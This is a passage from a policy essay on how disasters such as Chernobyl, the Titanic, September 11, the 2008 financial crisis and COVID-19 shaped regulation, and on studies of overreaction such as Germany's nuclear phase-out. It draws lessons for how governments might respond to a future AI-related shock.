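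People can expect a disaster and plan for it without wanting it to happen, as hospitals do when they train for train crashes. Hoping for a disaster is dangerous because it might influence what people do beforehand. A researcher who found a serious flaw in a power company's AI might delay reporting it, or put less effort into fixing it, if they thought a blackout would be politically useful. One of Elmore's readers suggested that campaigners instead hope for "windows of opportunity", meaning any moments when officials are unusually willing to listen. A convincing laboratory demonstration could create such a moment without hurting anyone, although people who have dismissed earlier laboratory results might dismiss that one too.

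## Historical shocks and the rules that followed

Governments have passed sweeping laws within weeks of some disasters and are still negotiating years after others. The speed has depended a good deal on whether someone had already drafted a response. Historians and lawyers still disagree about whether several of these responses were good ones.

### The Cuban missile crisis and Sputnik

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for 13 days the two countries came close to nuclear war. Slow communication made the crisis more dangerous. American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long letter from Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, known as the hotline. That August they and the United Kingdom signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty,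 which forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a nuclear test ban since 1958. In August 1962, two months before the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans and the British proposed a draft that banned all tests except underground ones, and the Soviet Union rejected it. A complete ban would have required inspections on Soviet soil to tell underground explosions from earthquakes, whereas each side could detect the other's above-ground tests from a distance. The 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests, because neither side could verify a ban on them to the other's satisfaction. The crisis created the political will to agree to a ban that had already been drafted.

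Both measures worked as intended. Leaders used the hotline during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967 to explain what their fleets were doing, and radioactive fallout declined. But the treaty did little to slow the arms race. The superpowers moved their tests underground and carried out more after 1963 than before, and France and China refused to sign. A review of when shocks lead to international agreements, published in The Option Space, a newsletter on the geopolitics of AI, suggests that the hotline and the test ban helped make possible the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the first limits on strategic weapons in 1972. That is plausible, though the order of events doesn't prove it. Soviet leaders also concluded from the crisis that they had been too weak, and built missiles until their arsenal rivalled the American one.

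Five years before the crisis, a different shock, the launch of Sputnik, had sped up the race between the United States and the Soviet Union. Most Americans were vaguely aware that the Soviets had a hydrogen bomb and had tested a long-range missile, but few worried much until Sputnik became the first satellite in orbit in October 1957. Within a year Congress had created NASA and voted large sums for science education. Politicians warned of a "missile gap" and demanded more missiles, although the United States turned out to be ahead. Sputnik hurt nobody, but it frightened Americans because a rival had succeeded, so the obvious response was to catch up. An impressive and threatening AI system from a rival country could also speed up a race, even if an accident with the same system would have made people cautious.

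### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

On 28 March 1979 a cooling failure and operator errors melted part of a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The plant released very little radiation and nobody died immediately, but officials contradicted one another and about 140,000 people left the area. A film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant had opened 12 days earlier. President Carter appointed a commission, whose report led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reform operator training and emergency planning.

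The industry also began to inspect itself. In December 1979, nine months after the accident, the companies that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sets standards, sends teams to inspect each plant, and lets company executives see how their plants compare. The US Navy's strict reactor programme was a model for INPO, whose first head was a retired admiral, but no one had drafted a plan for such a body before the accident.

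In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees credited INPO with making American plants much safer. His explanation, reflected in the title, was that another meltdown anywhere could have closed every company's reactors, so each had an interest in how well the others ran theirs. But self-inspection had limits. INPO keeps its ratings confidential, and both its inspectors and the government's missed a large hole that acid had eaten in the reactor lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Workers found the hole in 2002.

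AI companies might copy INPO if they thought one developer's disaster would shut down all of them, but they would find it harder to cooperate. Most American electricity companies at the time had a monopoly in their own territory and lost nothing by helping another company run its plant well. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a developer that shared its methods might help a rival overtake it.

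Three Mile Island produced no treaty, since the harm stayed within one country and American regulators could fix the faults themselves. Foreign governments sent observers and asked for the reports. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-affiliated nuclear body, began offering countries safety reviews on request. It also published voluntary guidelines in 1984 and 1985 on how countries should warn and help one another after an accident.

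Those guidelines soon proved useful, after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing at first. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected abnormal radiation, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only after Swedish pressure. By late September, IAEA members had adopted two binding conventions. One requires a country to notify others of a nuclear accident whose radiation could reach them, and the other covers emergency assistance.

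The Option Space argues that governments probably could not have moved so fast without the IAEA. The Soviet Union was already a member, both sides in the Cold War trusted the agency's experts, and its staff could draft treaties. A new forum would probably have taken much longer. Even the treaty banning landmines, which was negotiated through a deliberately fast process, took 14 months. Plant operators around the world also founded an association modelled on INPO. The response to the second accident therefore built on work done after the first in two ways.

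The notification convention addressed the Soviet Union's silence after Chernobyl but did nothing to make reactors safer. Governments did not adopt a general treaty on nuclear power plant safety until 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports, with no penalties. Governments also did not repeat the quick treaty-making of 1986 after the 2011 accident at Fukushima, which had the same official severity rating as Chernobyl. IAEA members adopted only a non-binding plan.

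### The Titanic and the Eastland

When the *Titanic* sank in April 1912, about 1,500 of the roughly 2,200 people on board died. The ship had lifeboat places for 1,178, which was more than the law required. British rules set the number of boats by a ship's size, but the top category began at 10,000 tons and the *Titanic* measured about 46,000. Officials had been discussing an update to the rules before the disaster. In January 1914, 21 months later, the leading maritime countries signed the first international convention on safety at sea. It required lifeboat places for everyone on board and a continuous radio watch, and set up an ice patrol. The First World War prevented the convention from taking effect as planned, but later versions still govern shipping.

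The United States passed its own law, the Seamen's Act, in March 1915. Andrew Furuseth, the leader of the sailors' union, had spent two decades campaigning for much of it, mainly because he wanted sailors to be free to quit their jobs. The sinking of the *Titanic* gave him a new argument for the bill, and the final act combined labour rights with rules on lifeboats. During the debate, the manager of a Great Lakes shipping company warned Congress that some of its shallow vessels would roll over if they had to carry so many lifeboats on their upper decks.

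On 24 July 1915 the *Eastland*, a Great Lakes excursion steamer with about 2,500 people aboard, rolled over at its dock in Chicago, and 844 of them died. Three weeks earlier its owners had added three lifeboats and six rafts to the upper decks. George Hilton, an economist who specialised in transport history, argued in *Eastland: Legacy of the Titanic* (1995) that this safety measure, prompted by the Titanic disaster, helped cause the capsizing by adding weight to a ship that was already unstable.

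Others have put more blame on the ship and its crew. The *Eastland* had nearly capsized in 1904, long before anyone added the boats, and a court later held the chief engineer responsible because he had not filled the ballast tanks properly. The lifeboat rules in the Seamen's Act weren't yet in force when the ship capsized, and the owners had a commercial motive for adding boats, since more lifeboat places allowed them to carry more passengers. These facts weaken the claim that the law itself sank the ship, but they are compatible with Hilton's point about the weight, because a ship can capsize from several causes together. The safest conclusion is that "boats for all" was a sound rule for ocean liners, and that somebody should have checked the stability of smaller ships before applying it to them.

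### The attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Patriot Act

Congress passed the Patriot Act within about six weeks of the September 11 attacks, and President Bush signed it on 26 October 2001. Only one senator voted against it. The act made it easier for investigators to tap phones, obtain business records and share intelligence. Officials could write it so quickly because the Justice Department had wanted many of these powers for years, and Congress had refused some of them in the 1990s.

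Many members of both parties were uneasy about the new powers, so Congress added sunset clauses to 16 sections of the act. Those sections would expire on a set date unless Congress voted to renew them, but little of the act lapsed at first.

In March 2006 Congress made 14 of the 16 sections permanent and renewed the other two. That May the secret court that oversees intelligence surveillance first allowed the National Security Agency to use one of those two, which covered business records, to collect the details of most Americans' phone calls in bulk. Congress renewed that section in 2010 and 2011, when the public, and probably many legislators, did not know about the programme. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, revealed it in 2013. A federal oversight board then reported that it had found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation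 involving a threat to the United States. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, and the section lapsed in 2020.

A sunset clause guarantees a second vote, but legislators can only vote on what they know, and in this case the government kept the most important fact secret. Congress also set no end date for some provisions, including one that made it easier for the FBI to demand records without a judge's approval. In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general found that agents had widely misused that power. Secrecy could also cause a sunset clause in an AI law to fail if companies were free to withhold incident data from the legislators reviewing the law.

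### Romano and Coffee on the 2008 financial crisis

The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, and the Dodd-Frank Act became law 22 months later. The act brought large banks under closer supervision, restricted them from trading for their own accounts, and created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Elizabeth Warren had proposed in 2007 when she was a law professor. Congress left most of the details to regulators. The act called for 400 rules and 87 studies, and by its first anniversary the agencies had missed 104 deadlines.

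Two American law professors have argued for years about what such laws show. Roberta Romano of Yale thinks Congress acts fastest when it knows least. In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, she explains that legislators who want to be re-elected have to act in a crisis, even if nobody yet understands what caused it. They adopt whatever proposals are available, including some designed for quite different problems. Delegating the details lets them take credit if the law works and blame the regulators if it doesn't.

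Her main example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at several large companies. One section required auditors to check each company's internal financial controls. Congress copied this requirement from a 1991 law on banks, and Romano says that nobody analysed what it would cost companies of other types and sizes. Congress took eight years to exempt even the smallest companies. The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated ordinary banking from investment banking, stayed in force for decades after experts broadly agreed that it was flawed. In the abstract of her postscript, *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, she describes a ratchet in which each crisis adds regulation and little of it is later removed.

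Romano would put a sunset clause in every financial law passed in a crisis. After five or six years, a panel of independent experts with its own budget would judge the law by criteria written into it, such as whether banks had become more stable and whether small businesses were paying more for credit. Congress would have to vote on the panel's recommendation by a fixed date. She would also let regulators exempt some firms from a rule so they could compare the results.

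In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), John Coffee of Columbia thinks the greater danger is that good rules will disappear. He relies on the economist Mancur Olson's theory that small, well-organised groups usually defeat large, scattered ones. Suppose a rule saves 100 million people $10 each and costs ten banks $50 million each. The public gains twice as much as the banks lose, but $10 is too little for anyone to lobby over. Only a crisis makes the public angry enough to win. Once the anger fades, regulators write weak rules and enforce them halfheartedly, and eventually legislators cut the law back. Coffee calls this rise and fall the "Regulatory Sine Curve" and traces it to Parliament's reaction to the South Sea Bubble of 1720.

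The strongest evidence in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) concerns bonuses. Citigroup lost $27.7 billion in the 2008 financial crisis and still set aside $5.33 billion for bonuses, which encouraged its bankers to keep closing risky deals. Dodd-Frank told regulators to discourage pay that could lead to large losses. They proposed rules in 2011 and circulated new ones in 2016, but adopted neither and had shelved the project by 2018. That year, Congress raised the asset threshold at which a bank automatically faces the strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Coffee admits that the original threshold was probably too low, but points out that Countrywide, the largest lender of high-risk mortgages before the crisis, would have fallen between the two.

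Later events gave that warning some support. Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion in assets, failed in March 2023. In its own review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that looser rules after 2018 and less assertive supervision had made the problems harder to correct. Stricter rules might not have saved the bank, because the Federal Reserve had done little stress testing for the sharp rise in interest rates that ruined it.

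In her reply to Coffee, Romano denies that business faces a disorganised public. She says unions, public pension funds and trial lawyers lobby Congress all the time, and large and small companies often want different things. If lobbyists do control the regulators, she argues, that is a reason for sunset reviews, because public hearings in Congress are harder to capture than technical rule-making. She also says Coffee contradicts himself by claiming both that regulators soon repair the flaws in crisis laws and that industry persuades them to gut those laws.

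The last charge is weaker than it looks, because companies lobby against rules that cost them money, and that pressure could remove good rules as well as bad ones. Romano's argument about the power of the financial industry is stronger. *After Dodd-Frank* (Ziegler and Woolley, 2015) examined how regulators wrote the rules on derivatives and on risks to the financial system as a whole. It found that several small organisations had joined with other groups in a "stability alliance", which kept industry from dominating as much as it had after earlier reforms. But the study came out before the 2018 rollback, so the alliance may have only delayed the decline that Coffee predicted.

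Coffee and Romano often draw opposite conclusions from the same facts. Coffee says that Congress and regulators quickly cut back the Sarbanes-Oxley audit rule, and cites a relaxation in 2006. Romano says that this took eight years, and that the regulators acted mostly because Congress was threatening to. Dodd-Frank later allowed regulators to help shareholders nominate directors, but a court struck down the resulting rule because the regulator had not analysed its costs properly. Coffee sees the ruling as a victory for a business lobby, while Romano asks how agencies could write hundreds of new rules well if they failed with one they had been working on for over a decade.

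Coffee also objected that Romano had no evidence that sunset clauses work. Romano cites the American states, 35 of which passed sunset laws for their agencies in the late 1970s. States reviewed agencies under these laws, closing some minor ones and improving others, but she concedes that the research is limited and mostly qualitative. Several states gave up the reviews because they took too much of legislators' time, so she would have a panel do them.

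Dodd-Frank suggests a stronger objection. A five-year review would have reached Congress in 2015, when Republicans, nearly all of whom had opposed the act, controlled both chambers. With a sunset clause, they could have ended the law by declining to renew it. Because there was none, they had to pass a new law, and in 2018 they managed only a partial repeal. Romano's guaranteed vote would prevent a minority from blocking renewal, but it would not help if the majority wanted the law to end.

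Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, had proposed a version that avoids this problem. An expert review would still force a vote, but the programme would continue if Congress did not adopt the recommendation. Romano wants a second look with better information. For an AI law passed after a shock, Breyer's version would keep most of that, with less risk of the outcome Coffee fears.

### COVID-19 and the unfinished Pandemic Agreement

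The COVID-19 pandemic was a far larger shock than the others, and the international response has been the slowest. Earlier outbreaks had been warnings. After SARS in 2003, countries strengthened their duty to report outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO), but Ebola in 2014 led to no new binding agreement. WHO's members decided to negotiate a pandemic treaty in December 2021 and adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the emergency began.

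No country has ratified the WHO pandemic agreement, because one annex is missing. The annex would require countries to share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens quickly, and would set out what they get in return, such as vaccines and treatments. Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* reported in May 2026 that countries can't sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is ready. Negotiators had run out of time to finish it before that year's World Health Assembly.

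Rich and poor countries disagree about who should be able to use the data and on what terms. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, developed countries want anonymous access to the sequences. A company could then develop a vaccine from a sequence without anyone knowing it owed something to the country that supplied it. In September negotiators were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential", though Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, described the talks as calm and slowly converging. In November WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the new target. Even if negotiators meet that target, the agreement has no enforcement authority, and the United States, which has left WHO, is not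 taking part.

In the United States, however, some of the response to COVID-19 limited public-health powers and funding. The White House proposed a preparedness programme of about $65 billion in 2021, but Congress funded little of it. By that autumn, at least 26 states had passed laws that permanently limited public-health powers, for example by letting legislators cancel a health officer's orders. In 2025 the federal government moved to cancel about $11 billion in public-health grants left over from the pandemic. It also ended projects worth nearly $500 million on mRNA vaccines, the type developed fastest against COVID-19.

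Supporters of the state laws argued that unelected officials had closed schools and businesses for long periods, and that voters wanted more say over such decisions. But because of these laws, some health officers would have fewer powers in a worse pandemic. After COVID-19, many people were angrier about the response than about the lack of preparation. An AI shock could cause a similar backlash if a government shut down services that people relied on, or used emergency powers in a way that looked excessive once the danger had passed.

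### What separates the cases

The table gives the time from each event to the first major measures, and what negotiators or legislators had to work from.

| Shock | Measure | Time taken | Earlier draft or model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Hotline; partial test ban | 8 months; 9 months | Draft test ban from two months earlier |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | INPO | 9 months | Navy practice, but no draft |
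| Chernobyl, 1986 | Notification and assistance conventions | 5 months | IAEA guidelines |
| *Titanic*, 1912 | Convention on safety at sea | 21 months | Proposals to update British rules |
| Attacks of September 2001 | Patriot Act | 6 weeks | Powers the Justice Department had long wanted |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act | 22 months | Some parts, such as the consumer bureau |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Pandemic Agreement | More than 5 years, not in force | Older health regulations, but no draft treaty |

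The Patriot Act and the Chernobyl conventions were the fastest of these responses, and both relied heavily on existing texts. A draft also needs political agreement. The same test ban proposal had failed a year before it was accepted. Having a draft ready also doesn't ensure a good law. The Patriot Act was the best prepared of these laws, in the sense that its supporters knew exactly what they wanted, but Congress later had to undo part of it.

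The Option Space lists five conditions that make an international agreement more likely: a trusted institution that can bring countries together, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, aligned political interests, and a ready solution. Chernobyl met all five, but Three Mile Island did not harm other countries. COVID-19 harmed every country and the WHO already existed, but governments disagreed about whether the virus came from animals or a laboratory, and they competed for vaccines.

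Governments can reach an agreement without a disaster. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed to limit the chemicals that caused it, because the UN's environment programme had already done the diplomatic preparation and DuPont, a leading manufacturer, had found alternatives it could sell.

AI would do badly on this list. The Option Space notes that no international body for AI has the IAEA's combination of technical knowledge and diplomatic standing, and that investigators may struggle to tell whether a failure came from the model, the way a company deployed it, or an attacker. However, it derives the conditions from the same few cases it uses them to explain, and describes them as a rough map. The list also covers only whether countries reach an agreement. By that standard Three Mile Island counts as a failure, although INPO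 may have prevented more accidents than the Chernobyl conventions did.

The measures that have aged best were mostly narrow ones aimed at a failure everyone could see. Messages had been too slow during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, so the superpowers installed a hotline. The Soviet Union hid the Chernobyl accident in 1986, so countries promised to report nuclear accidents. Broad laws such as the Patriot Act and Dodd-Frank gave opponents more to attack and agencies more to get wrong. By analogy, requiring AI companies to report serious incidents within days would be safer to pass in a hurry than a complete licensing system. But the narrow measures did not address the larger dangers. The hotline did not reduce the number of missiles, and the notification convention did not make Soviet reactors safer.

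### Why these cases may mislead

People remember the disasters that led to change. In *Recalibrating risk*, the closing chapter of *Policy Shock*, a book on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) acknowledge that they mostly chose cases in which regulation changed. They wanted to learn how it changes, not estimate how often. The responses in the book range from cosmetic gestures that disguise inaction to better incentives, more transparency, reorganised agencies and stricter standards. Balleisen and colleagues suggest that mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may have led to no significant regulatory change. They also cite the 1990 American acid rain programme as a major reform that no crisis preceded.

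This selection could make new rules seem much more likely to follow a shock than they are. Suppose that 20 out of 100 shocks lead to important new rules, and that historians write about all 20 but only five of the other 80. A reader of the histories would find that rules followed 20 of the 25 shocks, or 80%, when the true rate was 20%. Nobody knows the real numbers, so the cases in the table can show how rules come about after a shock but not how likely they are.

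None of the cases involves a technology improving as fast as AI. Nuclear weapons came closest, since the superpowers went from their first atomic bombs to hydrogen bombs in less than a decade. Reactors and ships changed slowly, so the IAEA's 1985 guidelines still suited the reactors in use in 1986, and a convention on lifeboats could stay useful for years. An AI law drafted before a shock might describe systems that developers no longer use by the time Congress passes it.

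Finance may be a better guide than nuclear power. Romano points out that banks respond to rules, often in ways that nobody predicted, so a rule that was right at first can soon be wrong. The same is likely to be true of AI companies. Dodd-Frank's $50 billion threshold resembles the thresholds in AI laws that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, advise policymakers to include a way of changing such thresholds over time, and warn that early choices can shape a technology's governance for a long time. Romano's five or six years would be a long wait for a first review, since developers would by then be many generations past the models that legislators had in mind.

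Fast progress also leaves less time to learn from one shock before the next. The nuclear industry had seven years between Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and used them to build up INPO and write the guidelines that became a treaty. If a first AI shock led only to modest institutions like these, they might have to deal with much more capable systems within a year or two.

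## Statistical studies of disasters, policy change and overreaction

Statistical studies can avoid some of the bias in case histories by counting every disaster above a set size, including the many that governments soon forgot. A study of 85 countries found that those hit by unusually severe natural disasters did not improve their policies more than other countries did. Other researchers have measured the harm done by strong government or public reactions, at least one of which may have killed more people than the accident that prompted it.

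### Natural disasters in 85 countries

Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, tested whether disasters lead governments to prepare better for future ones. They used scores from the Hyogo Framework for Action, a 2005 international plan for reducing losses from natural hazards. Governments rated their own progress on 22 activities, from 1 for a minor achievement to 5 for a comprehensive one. The researchers measured policy change by subtracting each country's average score for 2007–2011 from its average for 2011–2015.

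They then measured how badly disasters had hit each country between 2007 and 2011, using economic losses and the numbers of events, deaths and people affected. A flood that is routine in one country can be extraordinary in another, so they compared each country's figures with its own average over the previous 10 to 40 years.

About three-quarters of the countries reported progress, and the average score rose by about 0.2 points. Countries with unusually frequent or severe disasters reported no more progress than the rest, and often slightly less. This held for rich and poor countries and for different types of hazard. Most of the progress must therefore have had other causes, perhaps including the framework, which gave every government the same list of tasks. Researchers who studied only the hard-hit countries might have credited disasters with improvements that most countries were making.

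The scores are weak evidence of what governments did, because officials were grading their own work. Nohrstedt and colleagues checked only two countries, Swaziland and Chile, against independent accounts. The scores can also miss a large reform in one industry, because they measure general disaster preparedness. Japan's score did not change, even though the 2011 earthquake and tsunami led it to replace its nuclear regulator and shut down its reactors.

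The study is also a poor test of what a single enormous shock would do. Its database includes events that killed as few as 10 people or affected as few as 100, and most events that small never reach the national agenda. It also combines several years of disasters into one figure per country, so one catastrophe can look the same as a run of moderately bad years.

### How a null average can hide large effects

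Countries responded very differently. Chile and Japan are both rich, and both suffered unusually large economic losses, 5.5 times the 30-year average in Chile and 3.4 times in Japan. Chile's score rose by 0.85 points, the second-largest gain in the sample, while Japan's stayed the same. The largest gain, 1.55 points, was in Swaziland, where disasters had affected fewer people than usual.

Suppose disasters badly hit 40 of the countries, prompting major reforms in three and changing nothing in the other 37. If each reform raised a country's score by a full point, the average for the 40 would rise by only 0.075 points. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that scores varied so much that a gap of up to about 0.18 points between two equal halves of the sample could easily be due to chance. A gap of that size is nearly as large as the average improvement over the whole period,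 so the study could have missed a moderate general effect as well as large effects in a few countries.

The statistical test was also insensitive to exceptions. For every pair of countries, it calculated how much policy change rose or fell with disaster severity, then took the median of the results. The median protects the result from odd data, but it would also hide three remarkable reforms.

The null result is therefore good evidence that disasters do not reliably produce large improvements, but not that they never do. Anyone who expects the next AI shock to transform policy needs a reason to think it will be an exception.

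### Which disasters change policy

Nohrstedt said in Uppsala University's *Natural hazard events and national risk reduction measures unconnected* (2021) that it was important to understand the political aftermath of a disaster and how it can affect the prospects for learning and change.

Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) uses news coverage and testimony to Congress to compare the debates that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. It found that much depended on who was already working on the problem. Scientists and engineers concerned with earthquakes were organised, and they used each large one to argue for better research and building standards. Hurricane policy had few such advocates, so Congress talked mostly about relief for the victims.

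The debates over oil spills and nuclear power had organised groups on both sides. The *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989 helped environmental groups end a long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. After Three Mile Island, opponents and supporters of nuclear power mostly continued their existing argument. Birkland's comparison covers only four policy areas in one country, and nuclear power had only one major accident there, so it explains the differences but doesn't establish how often each kind of aftermath occurs. AI has organised advocates with proposals and an industry that can oppose them, so it looks more like oil or nuclear power than hurricanes.

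Nohrstedt's team later studied local governments in *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide* (2022). Disasters again had a limited effect overall, but in countries with more capacity to adapt, cities that suffered larger economic losses took more action against the same kind of disaster and improved their general preparedness. Loss of life had little effect. When disasters became more frequent, cities did less about the kinds they had not recently experienced. If governments treat AI the same way, a cyberattack could lead to better cybersecurity while drawing attention away from biological weapons or loss of control.

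However, neither the country study nor the city study can estimate the effect of the first large disaster that the public blames on AI. Floods and earthquakes are familiar hazards, and companies don't cause them. The AI system behind a shock would probably have an identifiable developer, whom the public could blame and who would have a strong reason to dispute the cause. The novelty of the disaster could make people reconsider their beliefs, or leave officials without procedures for responding. Data on familiar hazards can't show which effect would be stronger.

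### The cost of Germany's nuclear phase-out

Within months of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany had permanently closed eight of its 17 reactors and decided to close the rest by 2022. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated the cost of the phase-out. They used hourly data and a machine-learning model to predict how much electricity each power plant would have produced up to 2017 with and without the closures.

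They estimate that the closures reduced nuclear output by 53 terawatt-hours a year, or 38%. Plants burning hard coal replaced more than half of that, and imports and gas supplied much of the rest. Air pollution from the extra coal and gas killed more than 1,100 people a year. Valued at $7.9 million per life, those deaths account for $8.7 billion of the total cost of about $12 billion a year.

The total is very uncertain. When Jarvis and colleagues used readings from pollution monitors near the plants instead of the plants' reported emissions, the cost of the deaths fell to $4.3 billion, which would reduce the total to about $7.6 billion. They preferred the higher estimate of the cost of the deaths because it covers more pollutants and uses better modelling of how pollution spreads. The journal version, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, 2022), gives a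 range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, which should replace the $12 billion.

The benefits of closing reactors are fewer accidents and less nuclear waste. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that Fukushima will cost Japan between $330 billion and $750 billion over 40 years. Even using the top of that range and the lowest published cost of the phase-out, €3 billion a year, the closures would have to prevent one such accident about every 220 years to be worth the money. With eight to ten reactors closed during the period studied, that is roughly one accident per 2,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The world's reactors had run for about 18,000 reactor-years by 2020, with two accidents on that scale, or one per 9,000. This rough calculation leaves out the savings on waste, and older reactors may be more dangerous than average. Still, it supports the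 paper's conclusion that the phase-out cost more than it was worth.

Fukushima may not have caused that cost, because Germany had already planned to give up nuclear power. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens that took office in 1998 negotiated a plan to close every reactor by 2022. Angela Merkel's government had only recently extended the reactors' lives into the 2030s when the accident happened, and it then returned to a version of the old plan.

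The study compares the closures with a Germany in which those reactors kept running. Fukushima was responsible for most of the cost if the extension would otherwise have lasted, but it only brought some closures forward if a later government would have cancelled the extension anyway. Nobody can observe which would have happened. The case also shows how a shock can revive a policy that its supporters had recently lost.

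The phase-out may also have sped up the building of wind and solar plants. After deciding to close the reactors, Germany raised its 2020 target for renewable electricity from 30% to 35% of the total. As an upper bound, Jarvis and colleagues considered a case in which renewable output in 2017 would have been 30 terawatt-hours lower without the phase-out. That is more than half of the annual nuclear output lost, so if the true figure is close to it, the closures did much less harm in the later years.

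The phase-out also hurt the electricity companies less than it first appears. Their nuclear plants' operating profits fell by about $1.6 billion a year, but the four companies that owned these plants also owned many coal and gas plants, which earned more because electricity prices rose. Jarvis and colleagues suggest this may have weakened the companies' opposition.

### Deaths in Japan after the reactors stopped

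Japan gradually shut down its remaining reactors after the Fukushima accident, and electricity became more expensive as companies burned more imported fuel. In a 2019 working paper, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi compared regions where prices had risen by different amounts and found that people used less electricity where it cost more. Deaths in very cold weather then increased, presumably because some people heated their homes less.

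The researchers estimated that higher electricity prices caused about 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 in Japan's 21 largest cities, which have 28% of its population. If the rest of the country had deaths at the same rate, the national figure would be about 4,600. They compared the city figure with an estimate of 1,232 deaths linked to the evacuation around the Fukushima plant, and concluded that stopping the reactors had killed more people than the accident had.

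The government also asked people to save electricity in summer. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) compared regions with different savings targets and found that the campaigns increased deaths, particularly on extremely hot days, mainly because people used less air conditioning. EPIC, an energy-policy institute at the University of Chicago, reports the paper's estimate as 7,710 early deaths a year from 2011 to 2015, mostly among the elderly.

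Over four years, that would be about 31,000 deaths, nearly seven times the national figure implied by Neidell and colleagues. Both estimates could be right, because Neidell and colleagues studied electricity prices and cold weather, while the other study covered public appeals to save electricity in hot weather. But prices and electricity-saving targets both changed after the accident, so a study of one could pick up some of the effect of the other.

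These deaths also can't all be attributed to an overreaction. The tsunami had wrecked one nuclear plant, and any responsible government would have inspected the others, so electricity would have been scarce for a while under any policy. Some of the harm came from how the government managed the shortage. Even without restarting any reactors, it could have told elderly people to keep their air conditioning on. A rushed response can therefore do harm even when its main aim is sound.

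### Road deaths after September 2001

People can also overreact without any new law. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans avoided flying, and some drove instead, which is much more dangerous per mile. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared fatal crashes in the last three months of 2001 with those in the same months of earlier years. He estimated that about 350 more people had died on the roads than expected, more than the number of passengers and crew killed on the four hijacked planes. In 2006 he put the figure for the 12 months after the attacks at about 1,500.

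The estimates are plausible but hard to confirm. About 42,000 people died on American roads each year, so 1,500 was less than 4% of the total. Changes in the weather or the economy could produce a difference of that size. A 2009 study by Jenny Su and colleagues found no clear national increase in driving beyond the existing trend. It found that deaths had risen mainly in the Northeast, near the attacks, along with signs of more driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs. The researchers suggested stress was the cause.

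Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in 2012 by comparing individual states. Road deaths had risen more in states where people drove more after the attacks, and driving had risen most where roads and cars were plentiful. This supports the original explanation, although stress may have contributed too.

Something similar could happen after an AI shock. If a government restricted commercial AI services that monitor for misuse, some users might switch to downloaded models that nobody monitors. Whether the restriction made people safer would depend on how many switched.

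### When a strong response is an overreaction

Studies of Germany, Japan and American roads begin after people have reacted to a shock, so they can measure the side effects of the reaction but not how often shocks lead to overreaction. They can also count harms in health and price records more easily than disasters that a precaution prevented, so they could make a good precaution look wasteful.

Economists can compare the cost of closing nuclear plants with decades of accident records, but AI has no such record for its worst risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert thought that an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 was over 12 times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. A law that removed a tenth of that risk would therefore prevent over 12 times as much expected harm with rapid progress as with slow progress. Legislators who expected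 different rates of progress could agree about the law's side effects and still disagree about whether it was an overreaction.

### How long attitudes changed after Fukushima

The 2011 Fukushima accident changed public attitudes to nuclear power for years in some countries but barely affected them in others. Jarvis and colleagues cite a 2015 survey in which more than 81% of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out. Gallup found that 57% of Americans favoured nuclear energy in early March 2011, just before the accident, and again a year later.

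For over a decade after the Fukushima accident, polls by the Japanese newspaper Asahi Shimbun found more opposition than support for restarting reactors. In February 2022, 38% were in favour and 47% against. A year later, 51% were in favour and 42% against, the first majority for restarting since the accident. German opinion had also turned. In April 2023, as Germany closed its last three reactors, a poll for the broadcaster ARD found that 59% thought ending nuclear power was wrong and 34% thought it was right.

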